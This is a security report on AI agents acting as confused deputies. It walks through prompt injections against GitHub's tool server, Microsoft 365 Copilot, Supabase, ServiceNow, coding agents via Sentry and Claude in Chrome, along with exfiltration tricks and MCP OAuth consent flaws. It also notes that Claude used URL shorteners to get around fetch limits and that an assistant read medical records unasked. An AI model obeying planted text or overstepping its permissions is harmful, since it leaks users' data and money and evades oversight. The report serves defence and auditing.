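An agent may have far more rights than it needs, even if nobody has exploited them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can read all meeting data when it needs only the requesting user's. It calls this "privilege compromise", although the example involves no attack. Excess rights make a confused deputy more likely and more harmful, and the remedy is to remove them. But an agent with only the rights it needs can still be a confused deputy. A payments agent must be able to make payments, so an attacker may be able to trick it into making one.

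Credential theft does not involve a deputy. The thief copies a token and uses it from another machine, which *Delegation Without Trust* lists as a separate threat. One defence is to bind the token to a key that only the agent has. Gallo points out that this binding determines who may present a token, but not whether a given use follows from the request that the holder is processing. Binding therefore does not stop a confused agent, which presents its own token from its own machine with the right key.

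A user can also misuse rights she does hold. If a finance manager who is authorized to make the payment tells an agent to pay her cousin's company, the agent gives her no power she lacked. The firm has a fraud problem, which it might address by requiring a second signature. Misuse can be hard to distinguish from a confused deputy. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agencies discuss this under behaviour risks, but the insider is outside the privileged IT group and the agent's permissions allow the deletion, so the scenario meets both Siu's test and Gallo's. The same request from an administrator who may delete those logs would be misuse of the administrator's own rights.

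Finally, an agent can overstep with no outside party involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases, such as Claude using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant that, when asked for recipe suggestions, looks up the user's medical records to check for dietary restrictions. In another of their examples, the assistant adds a skillet to the shopping cart because the recipe recommends a brand of pan. They call this drift because nobody commanded the purchase. It would be a content-driven case if the pan's maker had planted the recommendation to get agents to buy the pan, so the two cases can't be distinguished by looking at the cart alone.

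### An office agent

Suppose a wholesaler has an agent that works with mail, invoices, customer records and payments. The week's 20 invoices arrive in a shared mailbox, and each Friday the finance manager asks the agent to read them, pay those that are due and mark them as paid. A sales assistant uses the same agent to look up customers. The agent runs with the same four credentials no matter who is asking.

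The manager can use her own mailbox and the shared one, and has full rights to invoices, customer records and payments. The sales assistant can use her own mailbox and read customer records. An outside sender, such as a supplier or someone posing as one, has no rights in any of the systems. The last three columns of the table show the number of resources that the agent can reach but the writer can't, and every number above zero is a marked pair.

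| Right the agent holds | Resources in reach | Needed on Friday | Beyond the manager's rights | Beyond the sales assistant's rights | Beyond an outside sender's rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a mailbox | 30 | 1 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Send from a mailbox | 30 | 0 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Read an invoice | 4,000 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Edit an invoice | 4,000 | 20 | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Read a customer record | 9,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,000 |
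| Pay from a company account | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent can perform 17,062 combinations of operation and resource, but the Friday task needs 42, or about one in 400. Thirteen of the 18 pairs of writer and right are marked.

These counts show where there is excess, but they are a poor guide to danger. The payment row has the smallest numbers in the table, yet the payment key accepts any payee, so two accounts are enough to send money anywhere. For the ranking, it makes more sense to begin with what the operation does. Surapani and colleagues put external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments in their highest tier of risk, and some reads in the lowest. After that come the number of people who could try and how easily the firm could undo the harm. On this basis the 13 marks fall into six findings:

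1. An outside sender causes a payment. Anyone who knows the address can try, the money may be unrecoverable, and the Friday task brings the sender's text and the payment key together.
2. An outside sender obtains customer records, invoices or employees' mail. This takes one right to read and another to send. Surapani and colleagues list this combination as a threat of its own, because an agent may have permission for each call separately.
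3. An outside sender alters a stored invoice. New bank details on an invoice could redirect a payment that the manager later approves herself.
4. The sales assistant makes a payment or edits an invoice. The harm could be as great as in the findings above, but only an employee can try it this way.
5. The sales assistant reads invoices or colleagues' mail, or sends messages in their names.
6. The manager reads or sends from the 28 mailboxes that are not hers to use, perhaps without realising that the agent searched them.

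The last three findings are user-driven, and account for seven marks. The firm could clear them all by running each call with the rights of the employee who asked. That would leave the outside sender's six marks untouched, because on Fridays the employee who asks is the manager, and she may pay, edit invoices and read customer records. (The sales assistant can also email the shared mailbox, which puts her in the outside sender's position.)

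Removing rights the Friday task doesn't need would eliminate two of the six, sending mail and reading customer records. It would also limit the agent to one mailbox, 20 invoices and one account. Without the right to send mail, the agent has no obvious way to pass on what it reads. An outside sender could still try to make it edit an invoice or pay the wrong person, because the agent needs the rights to edit invoices and make payments to do its job.

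## What reported attacks on agents show

The wholesaler's office agent is invented, but researchers have attacked commercial products in much the same way. Published reports of six attacks from 2025 and 2026, all staged by researchers, trace the path from the attacker's text or request to the harm. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell protection for agents, which gives them a reason to choose striking examples and favourable settings. But the vendors that replied generally accepted that the attacks worked, and disagreed mainly about whether the behaviour was a flaw and whether they had fixed it.

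### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub is a website that hosts code in public and private repositories, and it offers a tool server that lets agents work with them. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the deputy was the Claude Desktop application, running Claude 4 Opus, with GitHub's server connected to the user's account, so the agent could read the user's private repositories. Anyone can open an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository. The researchers, posing as a stranger, opened one containing instructions for the agent.

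The user then asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the name of a private project, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call, but the researchers point out that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does.

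Invariant found the attack path with an automated scanner that looks for sequences of tool calls an outsider's text could trigger. Invariant concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem alone, because the server's code had no bug. The server had received valid requests from an account that was allowed to make them.

The firm's remedy is a rule, enforced outside the model, that limits an agent to one repository per session. Once the agent has read the public issues, the rule blocks any call that names a different repository. That would have stopped this leak, but it would also prevent a developer from having the agent copy a fix from one project to another. GitHub made a narrower change, announcing in August 2025 that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). A salary is not a credential, so such a scan would probably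 have missed what leaked in the demonstration.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving company material and adding it to the model's context. According to the United Nations University, it can draw on emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. Copilot was the deputy in this attack, with the employee's access to all of these sources, and the attacker needed only her email address.

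Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, reports that his team at Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose whatever else was in its context. Willison (2025) explains that the instructions in such attacks usually tell the model to write a link whose web address contains the private data. The attacker's server records the address when somebody clicks. EchoLeak did not need the click. A program can request a web address by itself, for example when it loads a picture. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe a chain of several bypasses. The email first evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and then got around a filter that removed links.

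Aim Labs reported the Copilot flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finalised a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Customers did not need to install anything. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

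EchoLeak showed that Copilot could pass on data without sending an email, so the wholesaler's agent may still be able to pass on what it reads after losing the right to send mail. An auditor therefore has to count links and images in the agent's replies among the ways data can leave, along with anything else that makes a program contact an outside address.

Researchers have since found other ways to get data out of agents. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports on weaknesses that let attackers extract customer records from Salesforce's agents through domain-name lookups. A lookup sends the name to a server that the domain's owner can control, so an attacker who owns the domain can collect records by having them written into the name. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak of tickets and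 internal documents from Atlassian's agent, despite an organisation's restrictions on web search.

### Tickets that carried data back to their authors

An attacker can use a support ticket both to send instructions to an agent and to receive stolen data, because the attacker writes the ticket and can read the reply. General Analysis, a security company, demonstrated this with Supabase, a hosted database service. The deputy was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, connected to Supabase's tool server. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the agent used a key called service_role, which bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about who may see which rows.

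The attacker in this demonstration was a customer who put instructions in a support message. When a developer asked the agent to list the latest tickets, the agent read the message, collected private data from elsewhere in the database and wrote the data into a text field that the customer could see. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) gives much the same account.

Supabase now recommends running the server in read-only mode by default. In this mode, queries run as a database user that cannot write, and the other tools that make changes are off. This would have stopped the customer from getting data out through the ticket, because the agent could not have written to it. The agent can still read private data, though, and could leak it if the team has also connected a tool for email or web requests.

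ServiceNow sells software for handling companies' internal requests, and its Now Assist agents can pass tasks to one another. In 2025, Aaron Costello, then at the security company AppOmni, showed how a junior user could exploit this. The deputies were an agent that reads and categorises incident tickets and a more powerful one that can read, create and update records. Both ran with the rights of the user who started the task, in this case an administrator.

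In one test, Costello used a ServiceNow account that could create tickets but not read other people's. He put an instruction in his own ticket to copy in the contents of a ticket he couldn't read, with the help of other agents if necessary. When an administrator had an agent process his ticket, that agent enlisted a second one, which copied the contents over. Costello then opened his ticket and read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, he got agents to email records out and to give a malicious user the administrator role.

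Costello found this by examining configuration settings. By default, agents published to the same channel joined one team and were visible to one another, often without the customer realising it. ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. AppOmni advises customers to separate agents into small teams and require a person's approval for tools that change records or send mail.

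The junior user who wrote the text was not entitled to read both tickets, so the four-step audit would flag this attack. Siu and colleagues' test would not flag it, because the administrator who started the task was entitled to read both.

### False error reports and coding agents

Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor can edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. Such an agent was the deputy in an attack that Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) calls "Agentjacking". The agent had the developer's privileges on the machine, which may also hold cloud keys and passwords for code repositories.

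The text came through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. A website that uses Sentry typically publishes a key in its page code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. The key only lets its holder submit reports, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish, but anyone who copies it can submit a false report.

The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker submits an error report with a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error.
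2. A developer asks the agent to deal with unresolved errors.
3. Sentry's tool server returns the false report with the real ones.
4. The agent follows the advice, which is to download and run a software package.

Tenet used its own package in the tests. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows and macOS and in automated cloud pipelines.

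This case is harder to filter than the GitHub one. A bug report that asks for a salary is out of place, but an error report that recommends installing a package may be genuine, and the developer has asked the agent to act on such reports. The agent would need to know who submitted the report, and the public key doesn't establish that.

Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June 2026. Sentry acknowledged the issue and added a filter for one specific string, according to VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*. The filter would likely miss versions of the attack that leave the string out.

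### A browser extension that accepted forged clicks

In the last of the six cases, the deputy was Claude in Chrome (also called Claude for Chrome), a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read and click on web pages. It could use every account the user was logged in to. The extension also accepted tasks from the claude.ai website, and several teams of researchers found that it did not properly check who had sent them, so an attack needed no hostile document.

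Koi, a security company, found that the Claude in Chrome extension accepted prompts from any subdomain of claude.ai, including one that hosted another company's CAPTCHA code. LayerX reported a broader problem in April 2026. Another extension with no special permissions could run a script inside the claude.ai page and send Claude in Chrome any prompt. Claude in Chrome checked that the message came from claude.ai but not which script had sent it. LayerX, which called Claude a confused deputy, used this flaw to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, take code from a private GitHub repository and send email in the user's name.

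Anthropic replied that it already knew of the issue and released an update on 6 May that required the user's approval for more actions. LayerX bypassed this requirement by starting the extension's side panel in the mode that acts without asking. Anthropic also replaced free-form prompts from the page with a list of nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

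Manifold Security then found that a forged click could start any of the nine. The extension responded to clicks on a particular element of the claude.ai page without checking the flag that browsers set to distinguish a person's click from one generated by a script. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the extension and confirmed the finding. By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but in "Act without asking" mode the task ran silently.

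Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026. Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem, and The Hacker News found no patch as of 14 July. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported the extension's general release in late August. An auditor can look for the missing check in the version a company uses, as The Hacker News did.

The attack resembles cross-site request forgery and has a similar remedy. The browser already identifies who made the request, so the receiving program only has to check that information. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), the list of tasks "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". Tymshare would have had the same problem with a list of forbidden file names.

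A related flaw let an attacker move from the browser to the whole computer. Claude Dispatch was a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* showed that an extension able to control claude.ai could submit such work as if it were the user. His demonstration used four prompts and automated clicks on the "Allow" buttons to make Claude install a package that opened the calculator. The command could run on a different computer from the one with the malicious extension if both were signed in to the same account.

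Anthropic accepted the report as valid and said it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of October. Removing the feature closes that path, but Weizman argues that the same trust in a logged-in web session remains in two other features, Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions.

### How often attackers use these methods

Staged attacks don't show how often real ones occur. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools to target agents this way. This is evidence of preparation, but it doesn't give a rate of successful attacks.

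Tenet's figures are the most concrete in these cases, but they measure exposure rather than attacks by criminals. The company searched for published Sentry keys, for instance in websites' source code, and found them for 2,388 organisations. A stranger could send a false error report to any of these organisations, whether or not a developer there lets an agent read such reports. Tenet also saw more than 100 agents act on its false errors in what it calls controlled testing. It says these included agents at real organisations, from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers, so some organisations are vulnerable in practice.

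Publicity is also a poor guide to what criminals do. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that published four different attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. This may reflect how many researchers are looking for attacks more than it reflects criminal activity.

A lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because these attacks leave few of the usual traces. In the GitHub case, the pull request came from the user's own account, through an application she had connected, so a security team searching its logs for failed logins or stolen passwords would find neither. To recognise the attack, the team would need a record of what the agent had read before each call, and would have to connect the pull request with the stranger's issue.

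### What tighter credentials would have stopped

In most of the cases, the attacker came in through a channel that existed to receive text from other people, such as a mailbox, an issue tracker or a support form. Closing the channel would defeat its purpose. The attackers also often collected the data from a place they could already read. This suggests an addition to the audit: for each person who can supply text, list the places which that person can read and the agent can write to. If the wholesaler's suppliers could view their own invoices online, for example, the agent's right to edit an invoice would be a way to leak customer records. (Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way out the "lethal trifecta".)

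The credentials worked as the services intended. Making them "tighter" could mean running the agent with the rights of the user who asked, or cutting those rights down further to what the task needs. The first measure solves the salary example, but it would have done little in these six cases, because the user was generally entitled to do what the attacker wanted.

It would have helped in a seventh case. ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises research by Zenity Labs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running companies' agents. The researchers got one publicly accessible agent to fetch its own temporary cloud credentials from an internal address and reveal them. Up to that point the agent was a confused deputy, because it reached an address that an outsider could not. The rest of the attack was credential theft, and the default role behind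 those credentials could read, change and delete every other agent in the same account and region.

| Case | Authority the deputy used | Who supplied the text or request | Were the user's own rights enough? | What a credential limited to the task would have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | The user's account | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes | Stopped the leak, if it covered only the public repository |
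| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The employee's access to mail and files | Anyone who could email her | Yes | Little, because the task is to search all of it |
| Supabase | A key that bypasses row-level security | A customer | Probably, if the developer ran the database | Stopped the leak, if it covered only the tickets |
| ServiceNow | The administrator's rights | A junior user | Yes | Stopped the copying, if the limit also applied to the second agent |
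| Coding agents and Sentry | The developer's account on the computer | Anyone with the public key | Yes | Reduced the damage, if the agent could not reach the developer's keys |
| Claude in Chrome | The user's logged-in sessions | Another browser extension | Yes | Little, because the forged tasks were ones the extension offered |
| Bedrock AgentCore | The agent's default cloud role | Anyone who could get text to the agent | No | Confined the damage to one agent |

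Supabase is marked "Probably" because a developer who administers a database can usually read every table in it, so replacing the all-access key with her personal login would probably have given the agent much the same access. A login limited to the support tickets would have protected the rest of the database, even though the agent would still have followed the customer's instructions.

Limits of this kind work best when someone can say in advance what the task needs. That is easy for an agent that categorises one ticket, though the limit must still apply when the agent hands work to another agent. It is much harder for Copilot, which employees use because they don't know where the answer is, and for a coding agent, which may have to install a package to fix a bug.

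## Securing consent and tokens between client, tool server and outside service

In most of the attacks above, an agent misused access its user had knowingly given it. In the consent-driven case, a tool server treats a user's consent to one program as consent to another. Developers can fix this flaw with ordinary web security measures.

### How OAuth grants access

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without giving it her password. The program is the *client*, and an *authorization server* issues its access tokens. The exchange has four steps:

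1. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The request contains a *client ID*, which identifies the program, a *redirect address*, where the browser should go afterwards, and a random *state value*.
2. The authorization server logs the user in and shows a *consent screen*, which asks whether this client may have the access it wants.
3. If she approves, the server sends her browser to the redirect address with a short-lived *authorization code* and the same state value.
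4. The client checks that the state value is the one it gave this browser, then exchanges the code for an access token.

Whoever controls the redirect address receives the code. MCP therefore also requires PKCE, in which the client generates a secret, sends a hash of it in step 1 and sends the secret itself in step 4. Someone who intercepts another client's code can't redeem it without the secret. PKCE doesn't help in the consent-driven case, because the attacker's own client starts the exchange and knows the secret.

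### A tool server between two exchanges

AI clients often connect to tool servers with no prior arrangement, so MCP has relied on clients registering themselves with an authorization server. Most existing services don't allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that only 27 of the 660 authorization servers it tested did.

Many companies work around this by making the tool server an intermediary. It acts as the authorization server for AI clients, and it is also a single client, registered once by hand, of the service behind it. For the woman who connected her assistant to an online file store, the two exchanges fit together like this:

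1. The assistant registers itself with the tool server and receives a client ID.
2. The assistant sends her browser to the tool server.
3. The tool server sends her browser on to the file store, using the tool server's own fixed client ID.
4. She approves, and the file store gives the tool server a code, which it exchanges for a file-store token.
5. The tool server sends her browser to the assistant's redirect address with a second code. The assistant exchanges this for a token that works at the tool server.

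The file store receives the same client ID in step 3 no matter which client started the process. The user's earlier approval therefore also covers the attacker's client, and step 5 sends the attacker the authorization code. The client ID doesn't show whom the intermediary is acting for, which is the information Amazon's external ID supplies.

Model Context Protocol lists four conditions for the attack, all of which have to hold:

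| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The tool server uses one fixed client ID at the outside service | The service has no earlier consent for the attacker's client, so it asks the user |
| Clients can register themselves with the tool server | The attacker can't obtain a client ID tied to his own redirect address |
| The outside service remembers consent | The service shows its consent screen again, and the user can refuse |
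| The tool server doesn't ask for consent to each client | The tool server asks the user about the attacker's client before it contacts the service |

Removing the remembered consent is the weakest of these defences. The outside service's consent screen would name the tool server, which the user already trusts, so she might approve again. The first and third conditions also depend on the outside service. The tool server's operator could turn off self-registration, but that would block clients that have no other way to register. The tool server's own consent check is therefore the main defence.

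### What each repair blocks

The tool server has to record which client IDs each user has approved, and check that record before sending the user's browser to the outside service. If the user hasn't approved a client, the server shows a consent page with the client's name, the access it requests and its redirect address. The address is important because an attacker can name his client "Claude Desktop", but he can't collect a code sent to an address he doesn't control. Obsidian Security found that some servers' consent pages left out such details.

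An attacker could instead use a client ID that the user has already approved and ask for the code to be sent to his own address. To block this, the tool server must compare the address in each request with the registered one, character by character. Exact matching does not stop an attacker who registered his own address, so some operators also restrict which addresses a client may register, for example to approved domains or the user's own computer. The payments company Square did so after receiving a report about its tool server, but Obsidian Security found that the restriction covered only new registrations, so clients registered earlier could still carry out the attack.

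Square's server already had a consent page, but the researchers had found a way around it. The attacker starts the exchange in his own browser and approves his own client on the consent page. He then copies the link to the outside service and sends it to the victim. The link takes her browser straight to the service, so she never sees the consent page or approves the attacker's client. The service has her earlier consent on record, and the tool server sends the resulting code to the attacker's client.

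The state value prevents this if the server ties it to the browser where the user approved the client. Once the user approves, the server stores the value in a cookie in that browser. When a browser returns from the outside service, the server compares the state value in the URL with the one in the cookie. The victim never approved the attacker's client, so her browser has no matching cookie. The server must not set the cookie before approval. If it set the cookie when displaying the consent page, a browser that had only opened the page would pass the check.

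FastMCP, a Python framework for building tool servers, had the same flaw. GitHub's *GHSA-RWW4-4W9C-7733* (2026) explains that FastMCP asked for consent but did not check that the returning browser was the one that had given it. The researchers confirmed the attack only with GitHub logins, but based on the code, any outside service that skips its consent screen for known clients was probably affected too. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) lists every version before 3.2.0 as vulnerable. An auditor should check the framework's version as well as the company's own code.

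The consent page also needs protection, because an attacker may try to get the user's approval without her knowledge. A malicious website could submit the form from her browser, or load the page in an invisible frame and trick her into clicking on it. An unguessable token in the form blocks the forged submission, and a response header can stop other sites from framing the page. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* adds that developers must sanitize client names and logo addresses before displaying them, because a malicious client could put a script in them.

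An attacker can also plant a cookie in a victim's browser. The website host Wix had a tool server whose consent cookie didn't identify a user. Obsidian Security showed that an attacker who controlled another Wix subdomain could put the cookie from his own approval into the victim's browser, so that the state check succeeded. The researchers simulated the hijacked subdomain on their own computer. Giving the cookie a name that starts with "__Host-" prevents the attack, because browsers then don't let one subdomain set it for another.

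An auditor can test most of these fixes with two browser profiles and a test client. The server should refuse a redirect address that differs from the registered one by one character. It should also refuse to issue a code if the tester approves the client in one profile and completes the exchange in the other.

### Why a tool server must not pass tokens on

After the two exchanges, the assistant has a token for the tool server, and the tool server has a token for the file store. Some developers use a single token for both connections. In *token passthrough*, a tool server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, and forwards it to the outside service.

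Obsidian Security found a tool server, which it doesn't name, whose tokens contained the user's username and access key for the service behind it. An attacker who obtained a token through the consent flaw could call that service directly, bypassing any limits or checks in the tool server.

Passthrough can also create a confused deputy. According to the Model Context Protocol, the outside service may trust a forwarded token because it assumes the tool server has validated it. Someone with a stolen token could then use the server as a relay, and the service's logs might attribute the requests to the wrong party. The standard therefore forbids passthrough. A tool server must accept only tokens meant for it and get a separate token for each service it calls.

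A token's *audience* is the recipient it is meant for. Suppose an authorization server issues a token with these contents:

- Issuer: login.example.com
- User: 4821
- Audience: files.example.com
- Scope: files:read
- Expires: 10:15

The result at ten o'clock depends on where the client presents the token and what it asks for:

| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Read a document at files.example.com | Accepted |
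| Delete a document at files.example.com | Refused with error 403, because the scope covers only reading |
| Read an appointment at calendar.example.com | Refused with error 401, because the token names another audience |

The calendar server refuses a token issued for another server, even if the token is genuine and unexpired and both servers trust the same authorization server. Without this check, anyone running a malicious tool server could take the tokens that users send it and use them at other servers. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this "audience confusion" and describes it as the most common exploit in production.

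Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to name the intended tool server in a "resource" field, both when it asks for authorization and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server then has to use that field to set the token's audience. FastMCP did not do so before version 2.14.2, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026). It issued tokens for a base address fixed at start-up instead of for the server the client had named, so a token could be reused at another tool server.

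Audience checks can also cause a server to reject requests that should work. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes one such failure, caused by a mismatched audience. A developer in a hurry could be tempted to fix the problem by turning off the check.

Even a correct audience check confirms only that a token was issued for the server receiving it, not that the user wanted a particular call. In the GitHub case, the agent used the user's own connection to the right server, so the check would not have stopped the attack.

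### What the July 2026 revision changed

The revision deprecated self-registration in favour of *client metadata documents*. With this method, a client's ID is the web address of a document in which the client's developer lists its name and redirect addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires the authorization server to check that the ID in the document matches the document's address, and that the requested redirect address is listed there. An attacker can therefore no longer use a well-known client's ID to have the authorization code sent to his own website, unless he controls the client's domain.

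Desktop programs are harder to protect because their redirect addresses usually point to the user's own computer, where a malicious program could be listening for the code. Authorization servers can't use the document to distinguish that program from the real client, so the standard directs them to display where the code will go and recommends an extra warning when all of a client's addresses are local.

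The tool server still needs to check consent when clients use metadata documents. An attacker can publish a document on his own domain, with his own redirect address, and get a valid client ID. If a tool server accepts documents from any domain, uses a fixed ID at the outside service and doesn't ask for consent itself, the original attack should work much as before. But Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) still words the consent rule as applying to each "dynamically registered client", meaning one that registered itself. Developers would be wise to apply the rule to every client, however the client got its ID.

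The other main change concerns *mix-up attacks*, in which the client is the confused deputy. A client may use many authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them tries to make the client send that server a code issued by an honest one. The client must now record which authorization server should respond and compare it with the issuer named in the response before redeeming the code. It must also store any registration credentials separately for each issuer.

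This protection is incomplete because authorization servers are only encouraged to name themselves in their responses. When the name is missing, the client must reject the response if the server has announced that it would include its name, but otherwise goes ahead. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, a later revision is expected to make the name compulsory.

The revision left much of MCP authorization unchanged. Authorization is still optional, and the rules on audience and passthrough predate the revision. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the changes as refinements rather than new concepts. Self-registration is deprecated but still works, and it can't be removed before late July 2027 because MCP policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. Anthropic lists it as the second choice for connecting services to Claude, after metadata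 documents, which are its replacement. Before the revision, Obsidian Security found that only 3 of 78 MCP authorization servers supported metadata documents.

### How many deployed servers have these flaws

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey. The researchers collected candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sent each an opening MCP message, identifying 7,973 live tool servers. They then tested 119 servers that used OAuth and allowed self-registration. Their software recorded the exchange between a real client and each server, altered individual values and checked what the server accepted. The researchers confirmed every reported flaw by hand, using their own accounts.

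Two other surveys covered different sets of servers. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, found servers through eleven sources, including code-hosting sites and package registries, and tested 414 of them live in July 2026. Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, analysed the code of 6,137 servers and ran some of them, to see whether each sensitive operation checked who was calling.

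| Survey | Servers | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live | 3,233 offered their tools without any authentication |
| Zhou and colleagues | 119 with OAuth and self-registration | 114 let anyone register any redirect address |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same 119 | 72 did not show the redirect address when asking for consent |
| Zhou and colleagues | The same 119 | 28 did not properly compare the redirect address with the registered one |
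| Zhou and colleagues | The same 119 | 7 let an attacker change a redirect address stored inside the state value |
| Padilla | 414 live | 380 did not use OAuth |
| Huang and colleagues | 6,137 | 2,846 had authorization that was missing, or that they stored and reused for other callers |

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers in detail and found at least one of nine types of flaw in every one. This result may not hold for all tool servers. The researchers chose servers with self-registration because registering by hand at each one would have taken too long, but fewer than half of the OAuth servers they found advertised self-registration. They also left out hundreds of servers that they couldn't reach or log in to.

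The figure of 114 is also not a count of servers open to the full consent attack. Accepting any redirect address gives the attacker a client ID, but the attack also requires that the outside service remember the user's consent and that the tool server not ask for separate consent. Of the 119 servers, 81 passed users on to an outside service, but the survey doesn't report how many of those met all four conditions.

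Padilla found that 92 per cent of servers lacked OAuth, well above the roughly 70 per cent in the larger survey. His sources may have included more experimental servers, since 42 per cent of those he confirmed in one round had disappeared three days later. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key. If it requires nothing, anyone who can reach the server can use the credentials behind it, so an attacker does not need a consent flaw. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 customer records.

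The flaw that Huang and colleagues measured arises after consent. A tool server obtains authorization once, stores it, and uses it for any later caller. This is dangerous on a server that several people or programs can reach, but it probably matters much less on a laptop where only one client can connect. The 46 per cent affected are therefore probably not all equally exposed.

Zhou and colleagues did not count how many servers skip the audience check or forward tokens. The evidence for those two failures comes from individual cases, such as FastMCP and the unnamed server whose tokens contained access keys.

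## Choosing whose credentials a tool call uses

A tool server that handles consent and tokens correctly still needs a credential each time it calls the service behind it, and that credential determines what the service can check. The wholesaler's office agent uses the same credentials for everyone, so the payment service can't tell the finance manager's request from the sales assistant's.

### Four kinds of credential

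In the simplest arrangement, the agent uses a *service account* for every user, and the account belongs to the agent or the company. The agent can instead use the user's own token, or one that names both the user and the agent. A company can also issue a new short-lived token for each task, with only the permissions the task needs.

| Credential | What the service can check | What its log shows | What it costs to run |
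|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Whether the agent may do this for anyone | The agent | There is one credential to look after, but every tool needs its own check on the user |
| The user's own token | Whether this user may do this | The user, as if she had acted herself | Each user has to connect her account, and the company has to store and renew the tokens |
| Token naming user and agent | Whether this user may do this, and whether this agent may do it for her | Both | The authorization server has to issue such tokens, and each service has to read both names |
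| Short-lived token for one task, naming both | The same, and whether the action is within the task's limits | Both | Someone has to translate each task into permissions, and long tasks need new tokens |

The identity company Auth0 describes an agent that helps engineers deal with outages. If the agent uses a service account, every code change appears under the name "incidents-bot", and the log doesn't show which engineer asked for it. Some organisations require a human author for each change, so their rules may block the bot's work altogether. If the agent uses one engineer's personal token instead, the log lists every action under her name, even when a colleague is on call.

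Having the agent add the user's name to each request doesn't fix the shared account, because the service has no proof of the name and must trust the agent unconditionally. A compromised agent can then act as any user of any customer organisation. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Implement on-behalf-of token exchange for multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, a guide originally from AWS, calls this arrangement "the textbook confused deputy".

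If the agent calls a service with the user's own token, the service can apply the rules it already has for that user, but its log can't distinguish the user's actions from the agent's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, treats this as a serious gap in accountability, according to Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025). The agent also usually can't forward the token it received from the user, because that token names a different audience, so it needs a separate token for each service.

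Collecting those tokens takes work because, as Sweeney (2026) points out in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, OAuth's consent step assumes a person at a browser, whereas a company may start many short-lived agents for each user. One solution is a token vault, which stores the tokens from a single round of consent and lets agents use them later. Auth0, which sells such a vault, says that investigators can then see which account and permissions an agent used and which workflow was running, but concedes that the audit trail remains incomplete.

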